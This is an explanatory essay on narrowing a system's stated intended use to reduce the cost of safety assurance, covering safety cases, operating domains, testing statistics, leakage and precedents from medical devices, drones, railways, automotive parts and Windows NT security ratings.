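# Restricting Intended Use to Make AI Assurance Affordable

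## What does it mean to approve a system for a stated use?

Restricting intended use is a way to make a system cheaper to certify. The maker states a narrow purpose and narrow operating conditions, gathers evidence that the system is safe within them, and receives approval for that use only. Makers of drugs, medical devices and aircraft have worked this way for decades, and makers of self-driving cars do so now. The approach is particularly appealing for artificial intelligence because the most capable AI models will attempt almost any task a user types in, and nobody knows how to gather evidence of safety for every such task. Evidence for one task, with known users in a known setting, seems easier to gather.

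Assurance means producing such evidence and an argument that connects it to a claim about the system. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured only if engineers have good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely. Engineers must state "rarely" as a number, such as once in a million demands. Much of the work on making AI more reliable does not meet this standard, because it improves the system without justifying a bound on how often it fails.

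A system's use determines which of its harmful behaviors matter. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. For example, if software estimates a child's bone age (the maturity of the skeleton) from a hand X-ray, an estimate two years too low is a hazard. The hazardous situation arises when a doctor consults that estimate while deciding whether to prescribe growth hormone, and the harm is treatment the child did not need. The same error harms nobody in a radiology lecture. An engineer therefore cannot finish the list of hazards without knowing where the software will run and who will act on its output.

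A safety case sets out the whole argument for inspection, dividing one main claim into smaller claims and supporting those with tests, analysis or operating records. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) takes the usual definition from an industry standard, which requires the argument to show that the risk is acceptable "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The limit on use is therefore part of the claim, and removing it produces a different claim that needs different evidence.

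An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers designed it to work, such as road types, weather, places and times of day. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) notes that Europe's aviation safety agency has extended the term to any AI-based system. An ODD covers less than an intended use because it describes the circumstances but not the purpose. Regulators now ask for an ODD and a safety case together. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. The rules rest on a safety-case approach, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). The draft also had manufacturers define the ODD, according to Sidley's interpretation in *A new global milestone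 for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Certification is the formal decision, by an authority or an accredited body, that a system meets set requirements for a stated use. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2025), made such a decision about MediAI-BA, a bone-age reader from the Korean company CRESCOM. The agency found it substantially equivalent to a competing product already on the market, but only "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure". The enclosure, a one-page form, limits the product to use by paediatric radiologists on left-hand X-rays of patients aged 2 to 18, and excludes children with growth disorders caused by congenital anomalies such as Down syndrome. A maker that wants a wider use has to go back to the assessors. In Britain, according to the NHS's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices*, the approved body, where one is involved,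 reviews any change to the intended purpose and may reassess the documentation if the change alters the balance of risk and benefit.

### What a complete use limit contains

Manufacturers set the limit in a statement of intended use. ISO defines intended use by the specifications, instructions and other information the manufacturer provides. The EU's AI Act uses the term "intended purpose", and its definition in *Article 3* also covers promotional and sales material, so a broad promise in a brochure counts as part of the intended purpose even if the manual is narrow.

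ISO lists six typical elements of an intended use. The table below applies them to an invented product, loosely modelled on MediAI-BA.

| Element | What the invented maker states | Something outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Medical indication | Estimating bone age when a doctor is investigating early or late growth | Guessing the legal age of a teenager who has no papers |
| Part of the body | Left hand and wrist, wholly in view, with no fracture or deformity | A knee, or a hand in plaster |
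| Patient population | Children from 4 to 15 with no congenital growth disorder | A boy of 17, or a girl with Down syndrome |
| User | Paediatric radiologists, who also make their own reading | A family doctor who copies the number into the notes |
| Environment | Hospital X-ray departments with listed makes of machine | A phone photograph of a printed film |
| Operating principle | A neural network, fixed at release, that turns one image into an age in years | A version that goes on learning from each hospital's images |

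Unlike the other elements, the operating principle restricts the maker more than the customer, because the maker cannot switch to a different algorithm and still rely on the old evidence.

Leaving a row blank does not save the maker any work. Under *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), guidance from the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, assessors assume the largest possible population if a maker does not fully specify the patients. The maker must then show that the product is safe and effective across that whole population. The regulator gives the example of an eye-screening product for "patients with diabetes" whose developers had trained it only on people between 40 and 70 with type 2 diabetes. The remedy is to write that age range and diabetes type into the statement, and to exclude people with type 1 explicitly.

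Each row also determines part of the testing. CRESCOM tested MediAI-BA on 600 X-rays of patients aged 2 to 18, taken at five American sites on machines from at least five manufacturers. In 89% of cases, the software's estimate was within half a year of the reference reading established by four human evaluators. The FDA clearance covers exactly the same ages. The test gives less support for restricting use to paediatric radiologists, because it measured the software's accuracy on its own and shows little about how radiologists behave once they see its estimate.

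The maker must also consider some uses outside the stated one. ISO defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. It may be deliberate or accidental, and professionals as well as lay people may be responsible. The AI Act's definition also covers misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The MHRA guidance says that makers of medical software must document such scenarios and use them in design and risk management. For the invented program, predictable misuse includes somebody submitting an image of a right hand or a family doctor copying the number, but probably not a horse breeder trying it on a foal.

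### Claim, capability and actual use

An approval directly concerns only the maker's claim about what a system is for, which is separate from what the system can do and what people do with it.

The bone-age reader can do little beyond its stated use. It takes an image and returns a number. It cannot draft a referral letter, recommend a dose or talk to a parent about the result, whatever a user tells it to do. It may well return an age for a right hand or a 17-year-old's hand, which are outside its stated use, and that age may even be correct. Ryan and McDermid point to a subtler mismatch. People describe an operating domain in human terms, such as road markings and weather, but a neural network works on arrays of numbers, so the conditions in which it performs well may differ from those described. They show an image recogniser that labelled a piece of street art as a bus. Even so, the main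 unknown about the bone-age reader is how accurate its age estimates are for different kinds of hand, which testers can measure.

People may still use an approved system outside its stated use. In medicine, off-label use means using an approved drug or device for a purpose, patient group or dose outside its approval. The share of all use that falls outside the limit can be called leakage. If hospitals run the invented program 1,000 times in a month, and 80 of those runs are on patients over 15, leakage is at least 8%.

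A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, far more than a narrow stated use covers. The AI Act's definition, in the same European Commission list, requires the model to be competent at many kinds of work, however its provider brings it to market. Its intended purpose depends on what the provider has written or advertised, so a company can change the purpose without changing the capability. Suppose it takes a large language model that also accepts images and offers it to hospitals as a bone-age reader, under the statement in the table. The claim is about as narrow as before, but the model can still write software, translate Portuguese and answer questions about chemistry, and it will do so for any user who asks, unless something prevents it.

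Regulators already face milder versions of this. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* covers a February 2026 meeting about medical products that run on language models. One of them, TORTUS, transcribes consultations and turns them into clinical notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest British risk class, but it was difficult to say when tidying notes becomes helping with a diagnosis. The organisers warned that AI systems may have capabilities beyond the scope that anyone has validated, and that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine a language model's output. Delegates also thought simple disclaimers were insufficient. These are views from one workshop and not the regulator's policy, but they describe a gap between what a product is meant to do and what it can do, which a hospital's X-ray software hardly has.

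It helps here to keep the model apart from the deployment. A deployment is a model put to work in a particular product, with its own users, instructions, tools and setting. The same model can sit underneath a note-taker for doctors, a homework tutor and a coding assistant, and most of what could go wrong in one of those products has no counterpart in the others. The AI Act has a similar division between a general-purpose model and the system that a "downstream provider" builds with it. (Its "deployer" is something else, the person or organisation that uses an AI system.)

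Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the difference between specific and general-purpose systems affects whether anyone can analyse the hazards at all. Engineers can anticipate the hazards of a specific function in a known environment. For a general-purpose system, they would have to consider every function that users might call on and every environment in which it might run, which is one reason given for the claim that a general-purpose model has no operational design domain (ODD). A narrow deployment can also block access to dangerous capabilities in the underlying model. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a medical advice system, which has no need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons and should be unable to do so. Stating this restriction in the manual is not enough, because somebody has to engineer it and then demonstrate that it works.

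### Four premises

A maker that restricts intended use in order to save on assurance relies on four premises:

1. A narrower claim costs less to support.
2. The maker can state the limit precisely.
3. The limit holds in use.
4. The narrower product survives in the market.

Limiting the circumstances in which a system must operate reduces what assurance has to establish, as Bloomfield and Rushby observe, and driving on a freeway is easier than driving on city streets. But the maker saves only on the parts of the intended use that it can give up. In a worked example in the MHRA guidance, a company wants approval for software that helps general practitioners detect gall bladder cancer by ultrasound in adults aged 18 to 70. Its data come from specialist radiographers at a single centre of excellence, using one type of ultrasound system on patients aged 43 to 79. The company narrows the age range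 to 45 to 75 and postpones the study of younger adults until after launch. It cannot drop the general practitioners, because the product is meant for them, so it has to study how they use the software, which delays approval by two years.

It is hard to define a stated use precisely. MediAI-BA's conditions rule out X-rays with "excessive motion" or "other major artifacts", and somebody has to judge what counts as excessive or major. Christensen and colleagues find that engineers can often give the range of a single operating condition easily, but that interactions between conditions can be almost impossible to define beforehand, for example where they depend on the weather. Terms such as "medical advice" can also be hard to apply. Delegates at the MHRA workshop regarded a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps as ordinarily lifestyle advice, but felt that it could be medical advice when the person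 is taking obesity medication. Anyone writing a rule against giving medical advice would have to decide that case and many like it.

If a system is used outside its stated use, the evidence for its approval remains true but does not cover what the system is now doing. The risk depends on what else the system can do. Used off-label, the bone-age program still produces a bone-age reading, though perhaps a worse one. A general-purpose model could be used for anything it is able to do, so the same rate of off-label use may carry a very different risk.

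The workshop delegates thought that strong guardrails, which keep a medical product within its validated functions, may also drive users to general-purpose models that give the same information without such restrictions. The premises also conflict with one another. Lowering the invented program's upper age limit from 15 to 12 would spare its maker some testing. But it would also exclude more teenagers, on whom hospitals might run the program anyway, and give those hospitals a reason to buy from someone else. The FDA compared MediAI-BA with a rival that had an upper limit of 16, and MediAI-BA came to market with a limit of 18.

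## Why does a narrower claim cost less to support?

A maker that states a narrow use can leave out part of the hazard analysis, record-keeping and testing. Excluding a hazard saves only the work on that hazard, but excluding a few operating conditions can cut the number of tests to a twelfth. Every maker has to limit its claim in some way. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the premise that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit.

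### Fewer hazards and lower stakes

Each hazard adds work. Analysts describe it, estimate how often it could cause harm and how badly, and write a requirement to control it. Engineers then link the requirement to part of the design, the code, a test and the test's result, so that an assessor can follow the links in either direction. Anyone who later changes the code has to recheck the links for every hazard it helps control. When the maker of the invented bone-age program excludes children with congenital growth disorders, it no longer has to address the hazard of misreading an unusually shaped bone. It therefore doesn't need a requirement to recognise such bones, X-rays to test that ability, or a recheck at every new release.

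Dropping a function also removes its interactions with the others. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of the worst recent accidents to unanticipated interactions among components that were each working as specified. Cutting a system from twelve functions to five reduces the number of pairs that could interfere with each other from 66 to 10.

A limit can also lower the standard that the remaining functions have to meet. Engineers generally treat risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. If a limit on use makes the worst harm a tenth as severe, the system can fail ten times as often for the same risk. Reducing exposure to a hazard has the same effect. If a delivery robot's owner keeps it indoors in winter, so that it meets ice on one trip in 1,000 instead of one in 10, its ice detector can fail a hundred times as often without causing more accidents.

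Safety standards apply this reasoning by setting levels. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four. At level 4, the strictest, a function that runs continuously must have a dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours, and at level 3 less than once in 10 million. To support the level 4 figure with 95% confidence from an operating record alone, a maker needs 300 million hours without a failure. Level 3 needs 30 million, which is still about 3,400 years on one machine. A use limit that moves a function down one level therefore cuts the required record by nine-tenths.

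### How conditions multiply the tests

Those hour counts come from the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when testing finds no failures. If a system fails with probability p on each independent case, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

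To show that a system fails at most once in 10,000 cases, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total, and if they see two, about 63,000. These figures hold only if testers can recognise a failure and draw cases in the same proportions as users will supply them. Testing 600 cases without a failure, the number of X-rays in the MediAI-BA test, would show only that the system fails at most once in 200 cases.

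Suppose the invented bone-age program serves five age bands, four makes of X-ray machine and three kinds of clinic, which makes 60 combinations. If a regulator wants the bound of one in 10,000 for each combination separately, the maker needs 60 × 30,000 trials, or 1.8 million. If the maker keeps all five age bands but sells only to one kind of clinic with one make of machine, five combinations remain and the total falls to 150,000.

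The wide claim is also harder to support. If the program's true failure rate is one in 100,000, a tenth of the rate allowed, it has a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure, and a 22% chance of doing so in all five combinations in the narrow claim. Over the 1.8 million trials for the wide claim, its maker should expect about 18 failures, spread over about 16 of the 60 combinations, and would have to extend the testing in each of those.

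### When breadth costs nothing

This saving in trials disappears if one average bound is enough. Testers can draw 30,000 cases at random from all 60 combinations, in proportion to actual use. If they see no failures, they have supported the bound of one in 10,000 for the mix as a whole. They would need the same 30,000 trials for a product with a single combination. A maker might still narrow the claim to exclude difficult cases and so improve the product's chance of passing.

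One group's failure rate can still be much higher than the average. If the 60 combinations are equally common, each gets about 500 of the 30,000 trials, and 500 clean trials can only bound that group's failure rate at 0.6%. The program could fail on 0.6% of four- to six-year-olds X-rayed at small clinics on one old make of machine, and on no one else, and its average failure rate would still be one in 10,000. If a new customer drew half its patients from that group and the rest from groups without failures, its failure rate would be 0.3%, thirty times the figure in the safety case.

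| What the maker has to show | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| One average bound over a fixed mix of 60 combinations | 30,000 |
| A separate bound for each of 5 combinations | 150,000 |
| A separate bound for each of 60 combinations | 1,800,000 |

A narrow claim saves trials when each group needs its own protection or when the mix of uses may shift. The mix often shifts as a product reaches new customers, and users may bring it the cases they find hardest. A change in use can also weaken evidence from past use. A company may propose an existing operating system for a critical product and cite its many hours without failure, but those hours are good evidence only if the new product will use the operating system as earlier products did.

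The twelvefold saving in the example is also close to a best case. Engineers who understand why a system works can sometimes show that several combinations are equivalent, for instance when two makes of machine deliver the same image, and test them together. This is much harder to show for a neural network because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment on training examples, which leaves its inner workings opaque.

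### Where testing runs out

For the most demanding systems, narrowing the conditions does not make testing practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years, and a single failure would give them only a poor estimate of the average. A maker that cut the operating conditions from 60 to one would still need those 114 years to test the remaining condition.

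Butler and Finelli also examined a way to get more out of each test, in which programmers find a bug, remove it, record how long the next one takes to appear, and extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. The flight target, at ten inputs a second, is about 3 failures per 10^15 inputs. On the fitted trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that target, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the projected time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

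Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. The expected test time depends on how many inputs the system receives during a mission. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target, and one that receives one a month needs 16 days. Restricting how often people rely on a system may therefore reduce testing time more than restricting where they use it. Butler and Finelli were cautious about this exception because flight controls take at least ten inputs a second and cannot be slowed down, slower systems usually need longer to process each input, and testers also have to work out whether each answer was right.

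The same limit applies to predictions from a clean record. An observer who starts with no view of the failure rate, and then watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, wrote that the dependability requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that developers do not usually demonstrate rigorously that software in the most critical roles meets them. Standards have not resolved this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest level, while another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

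Failure rates are still useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. An ordinary test programme can establish a failure-rate bound of one in 10,000, or one in a million where trials are cheap and automatic. A single car company would struggle to show that its self-driving cars match the human rate of fatal crashes, because that would take hundreds of millions of miles without a death.

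Aircraft makers rely on their understanding of the design to support safety claims that tests alone can't establish. Bloomfield and Rushby put the usual target for aircraft systems at less than one failure in a billion demands, which engineers support with a near-complete account of how the system works and how it controls each hazard. They consider such an account infeasible for machine learning. Narrowing the use can't make a rate of one in a billion testable, so if they are right, a use limit helps an AI product most by lowering the stakes until a testable failure rate is good enough. For example, a bone-age reader that a radiologist checks may need a bound of only one in 1,000.

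### A narrower theorem

A formal proof about a program avoids sampling because it covers every input the theorem applies to, including inputs no tester would think of trying. Such proofs used to be extremely laborious. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about twenty person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. The AI model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

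Much of the saving came from having an AI model write the proofs, but the choice of claim also helped. Maintainers of open-source libraries often write fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed a library random bytes to try to crash it. The researchers turned 239 of these harnesses into theorems automatically, so nobody had to write a specification by hand. Each theorem states that the program will finish normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. To raise that limit, the researchers would have to generate a new specification and repeat the proof. The theorems are also limited to single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

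A less obvious limit comes from the harnesses themselves. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a small invented library that lets a program open a stream of data, read from it and close it. The fuzz harness reads only once, and the prover shows that nothing can go wrong when it does. But the library has a bug that appears on the second read. If a program opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice, the library copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data. Reading in chunks is a normal way to use such a library, so although the theorem is true, a programmer would be wrong to take it to mean that the library is safe.

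Lim and colleagues found that the real harnesses for 29 of the libraries call, on average, 22.1% of the functions that each library offers to programmers. The figure is 58% for zlib, a compression library, and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. They then used AI agents to write wider harnesses, which accept any legal sequence of calls, and reached 89.3% on average. They have published the wider harnesses as open challenges for others to prove.

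The wide theorems are harder to prove mainly because they cover legal call sequences of any length, and the number of functions has little to do with it. A fuzz harness normally starts from a fresh state and makes a fixed series of calls, so a prover can follow the program from start to finish. When any legal sequence is allowed, there is no longest one to follow, so the prover has to find an invariant, a statement about the library's state that every legal call preserves. In the small example, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the data. Real libraries need invariants about memory, buffer ownership and several kinds of internal state. Widening a claim can therefore require a new kind of argument, and nobody can estimate how much work that will take by counting cases.

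A maker can also narrow a proof by choosing which properties to prove. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did this for the software library behind the messaging service Signal. Their AI agents proved that the library's unmodified machine code has certain security properties, such as authentication and forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages). Programmers lose less from this kind of limit if the proof covers the properties they care about.

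### Costs that a limit leaves in place or adds

A computer checks the Signal proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust the about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proofs rest on. A team that proved only one of the properties would need a shorter specification, but would still have to describe the processor. Other assurance work also has requirements that stay the same however narrow the claim is. A medical software company needs a quality system, test tools, version control and trained staff whether its product serves five combinations of patient and machine or sixty. It also has to justify its reliance on shared components such as the operating system, the compiler and any AI model it buys in.

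Fixed costs limit the saving. If fixed work makes up 40% of an assurance budget and testing the rest, cutting testing costs to a twelfth reduces the total by 55%. A company with many narrow products can spread the fixed costs over all of them, while a company with only one has to pay for all its assurance from sales in a smaller market.

A limit also creates work, because somebody has to keep use inside it, and the amount of work depends on the condition. Software can compare a patient's date of birth with an upper age limit in a few lines of conventional code, which engineers can verify thoroughly. Rejecting an X-ray of a hand in plaster is harder, because the software has to recognise plaster, probably with another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as a general difficulty with guards, the simpler components that check or override an AI system, because in many applications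 a guard cannot perceive its surroundings without AI.

The guard then needs evidence too. By the rule of three, testers who want to show that it misses at most one forbidden case in 1,000 need 3,000 forbidden cases with no miss. If the guard may be weak on any of many kinds of forbidden case, they need 3,000 of each kind. The claim about the guard can therefore have to cover the breadth that the maker removed from the main claim. This is a mild problem for the bone-age reader, which has few kinds of wrong input, but a much worse one for a filter on a language model, because users can phrase a forbidden request in countless ways.

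### What leakage does to the failure rate

Guards miss some cases and users ignore some instructions, so part of actual use will fall outside the limit. Let q be that share, the leakage. Let p be the failure rate inside the limit and r the failure rate outside it. Then

overall failure rate = (1 − q)p + qr.

If a system fails on one case in 10,000 inside its limit (p = 0.0001) and on 5% of cases outside it, and leakage is 1%, inside use contributes 0.000099 to the overall failure rate and outside use contributes 0.0005. The total is about 0.0006, six times the failure rate the maker has shown. The table gives the corresponding multiple for other values of q and r.

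| Leakage (q) | r = 0.1% | r = 5% | r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.0 × p | 1.1 × p | 3 × p |
| 0.2% | 1.0 × p | 2 × p | 21 × p |
| 1% | 1.1 × p | 6 × p | 101 × p |
| 8% | 1.7 × p | 41 × p | 801 × p |

A system can tolerate a good deal of leakage if its failure rate rises only moderately outside the approved use. If the bone-age program fails on one in 1,000 patients over the age limit, leakage of 8% less than doubles its overall failure rate. If it fails on 5% of those patients, the same leakage multiplies the overall rate by about forty. More work on the approved use would then do little to reduce the overall rate. In the example with 1% leakage, eliminating every failure inside the limit would reduce the total only from 0.0006 to 0.0005, whereas halving the leakage would reduce it to about 0.00035.

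The formula counts all failures as equally bad. If failures outside the limit do more harm, as they may with a general-purpose model, the maker has to weight them more heavily, and a small q matters more.

The maker usually does not know r, because the point of the limit was to avoid testing outside it. It can measure r, but that means doing some of the testing it had avoided. Otherwise, the only safe assumption is that every use outside the limit fails, so the overall failure rate could be almost p + q. To keep that sum below two in 10,000, the maker of the example system would have to show that leakage is below one in 10,000, which takes 30,000 monitored uses with none outside the limit. That is far fewer than the 1.65 million trials it saved by going from 60 combinations to five, but a hospital that runs 8% of its cases outside the limit would have 800 times the allowed leakage.

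## How do established safety fields use and enforce such limits?

A narrow claim saves money only while users stay within its limits, so someone has to enforce them. Drone regulators, railways, carmakers and computer-security agencies have given that job to different people, with mixed results.

### Drones: fewer people below, less to prove

Under the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a European drone operator can reduce the evidence it has to produce by choosing where to fly. SORA applies to flights that are too risky for the rules on ordinary hobby drones but do not need full aircraft certification. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed it, and staff of the drone companies Wing, Zipline and DJI were among the contributors to the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted the current version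 as guidance in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

Regulators set the target at fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, to match manned aviation. A drone that goes out of control over a field will probably hit nobody, so drones flown over fields can go out of control more often than drones flown over streets and still meet the target.

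The operator of a drone 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres a second first marks out the volume of air the drone will use and a buffer on the ground around it. The drone's size and speed, and the most densely populated part of that ground, determine a ground risk class from 1 to 10. Each extra class usually means about ten times as many people at risk. The operator can lower the class by one or two for precautions such as a parachute. A separate air risk class, from a to d, reflects how often the drone would meet manned aircraft, and is typically b for low flights over open country. Together, the two classes determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. The SAIL sets how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as maintenance, crew training and the drone's design.

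The table shows the results for this drone in air risk class b, with no precautions. The fees are British because Britain's Civil Aviation Authority runs its own version of SORA and publishes its charges for 2026/27 in *Charges for a UK SORA-based Operational Authorisation*.

| Ground below | Ground risk class | SAIL | Objectives: not required / low / medium / high | Who vouches for the design in the EU | UK fee |
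|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb, under 5,000 people per km² | 6 | V | 0 / 0 / 2 / 15 | EASA, with a type certificate | £17,300 |
| Houses on large plots, under 500 | 5 | IV | 0 / 0 / 13 / 4 | EASA, with a design verification report | £13,840 |
| Small farms, under 50 | 4 | III | 1 / 6 / 9 / 1 | The designer, if the national authority accepts its statement | £10,380 |
| Ground closed to outsiders | 1 | II | 6 / 10 / 1 / 0 | The designer, if the national authority accepts its statement | £3,806 |

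For an objective at the low level, the operator generally just declares that it complies, though the authority may ask to see the evidence. At the medium level, the operator normally submits the evidence, and at the high level, the authority or a body it designates verifies it. Moving the same drone from a suburb to small farms therefore reduces the number of objectives that need outside verification from 15 to one.

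At the CAA's rate of £346 an hour, the fees equal 50 hours of work for the suburb and 11 for the closed ground. They exclude the operator's and designer's work, which probably accounts for most of the saving. An operator can pay still less by accepting a scenario that the regulator has assessed in advance. A separate CAA schedule lists a fee of £524 for the version in which the operator only has to declare that it complies.

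A drone with a lighter approval may lose control more often, so SORA can require stronger containment, meaning ways of keeping it from flying away. The operator has to consider the surrounding area out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes, with a minimum of five kilometres. At level III, the example drone needs only the lowest grade of containment if that area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre, most people there are under shelter and no very large crowd is nearby. At level II, the threshold falls to 5,000. At any SAIL level, the highest grade of containment requires a report from EASA on the design. Under the guidance, operators should not add airspace they do not intend to use just to change which surroundings count.

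National authorities enforce these limits through the operator's authorisation, which sets out where and how the operator may fly. In Britain the authorisation lasts 12 months. The designer may not need a type certificate, but the operator must stay within the limits. On closed ground, for example, the operator is fully responsible for keeping outsiders away, and the authority may ask how it will do so.

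### Railways: conditions passed down a chain

A signalling supplier sells the same equipment to many railways and can't know how each will run it. Under the European standard EN 50129 (NEN, 2018), the supplier can write a safety case for the generic product and deal with the remaining hazards through safety-related application conditions, which are rules the customer must follow for the safety case to hold.

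Bitsch, Feucht and Gough (2009), in *Safety-Related Application Conditions*, describe how the signalling company Thales handles such conditions. In one typical condition, maintenance engineers must check a device's outputs with a test program at least once every 12 months. The supplier's calculated hazard rate assumes that no fault goes undiscovered for longer than that. If the device becomes dangerous only when a second fault occurs before the first is found, doubling the time between checks roughly doubles the hazard rate.

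The conditions are passed from component to product, then to system, and finally to the railway. At each stage, the engineers must either show with evidence that they have met a condition or pass it on. EN 50129 requires the supplier to link every condition to at least one hazard, name who must carry it out, and write it so that this person can understand it without other documents. An independent assessor then judges whether the system is fit for its purpose, and the railway decides whether to accept it. A railway can rely on an earlier assessment of a generic product, but every specific installation needs its own acceptance.

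The supplier saves by reusing one safety case and sometimes by simplifying the design. Bitsch and colleagues point out that a condition which is easy to fulfil can replace an expensive technical solution. But a project team may find it more comfortable to write a condition for somebody else to meet than to fix the problem, even when fixing it would be cheaper overall. A note in EN 50129 warns that more generic systems usually need more conditions, because their makers know less about how customers will use them, and that a long list of conditions can make a part expensive to integrate.

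Operating rules can also omit a condition that the manufacturer set. In September 2006, a Transrapid magnetic train hit a maintenance vehicle on a test track in Emsland, Germany, and 23 people died. According to the court judgment that Bitsch and colleagues cite, the manufacturer required staff to set an electronic barrier on the route during shunting, but the operating rules did not include this requirement.

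The industry has not abandoned the approach since the accident. A new edition of EN 50129 appeared in May 2026, and BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026 Railway Application* (2026) does not list the application conditions among its significant technical changes.

### Car parts: designing for an imagined car

A company may finish a microcontroller for car brakes before any carmaker has designed the car. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context" and lets its maker develop it for an assumed vehicle.

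The chip maker first assumes what the car will need. It might assume that the chip must meet the strictest of the standard's four integrity levels, and that another component will cut power to the brake motor within 10 milliseconds of an error signal. It designs and tests the chip on that basis and lists the assumptions in a safety manual. The company that builds the chip into a brake system then compares each assumption with the real car. If cutting the power actually takes 50 milliseconds, the company has to shorten the delay, have the chip changed, or show that the longer delay is safe.

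The chip maker can therefore use one body of evidence for many car models. The duty to check moves to the integrator, which can do it better because it knows the car. ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard, so much of the enforcement comes from contracts between companies and from the carmaker's liability for the finished vehicle. For the higher integrity levels, the standard also calls for an independent assessment.

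This arrangement suits buyers who employ engineers to read a safety manual. It depends even more on the chip maker, which can list only the assumptions it is aware of.

### Windows NT: a rating without the network

In security evaluation, assessors examine a product in one exact setup, the "evaluated configuration", and the result applies only to that setup. From the 1980s, a centre within the US National Security Agency (NSA) rated operating systems against criteria called the Orange Book. A system rated C2 had to identify each user, let users control who could read their files, and keep a record for auditors. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* explains that a separate "Red Book" interpreted the criteria for networks.

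Microsoft's Windows NT received a C2 rating in 1995. The rating covered only the base operating system, according to Microsoft's later documentation in *C2 Security*, and the evaluation of networking was still under way. Microsoft had also left out some other components that it expected to pass, to save time by reducing the NSA's workload, according to its support article *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT*.

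Buyers had to duplicate the evaluated setup themselves. According to *Evaluation versus Certification*, they could obtain a list of the hardware and features evaluators had used when examining NT. They also needed a separate certification of their own site, covering everything from backups to security guards. Microsoft (2000) later published a checklist for reproducing the evaluated setup of NT Server 4.0, but warned that following it would not make an installation C2-compliant.

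Companies bought NT Server mainly to share files, printers and programs over a network, so few can have run the 1995 version in its rated form, which had no network. Even people responsible for security could overlook this limit. In September 1995, GCN's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) quoted the chief information officer of the Pentagon's information systems agency on a reported vulnerability in NT. She said that she had approved the agency's NT installations and that she looked to the NSA, which had "just certified Windows NT as a C2 system". She was treating the NSA's rating of one configuration as a judgement about NT in general.

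On 2 December 1999, the government announced a rating for NT 4.0 that included networking, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). It covered servers and workstations in six roles, listed in Microsoft's *Deploying Windows NT 4.0 in a C2 Evaluated Configuration*. NT 4.0's successor, Windows 2000, went on sale eleven weeks later. Because its earlier claim was narrow, Microsoft could advertise a rating more than four years before it had one that matched how most customers used the product.

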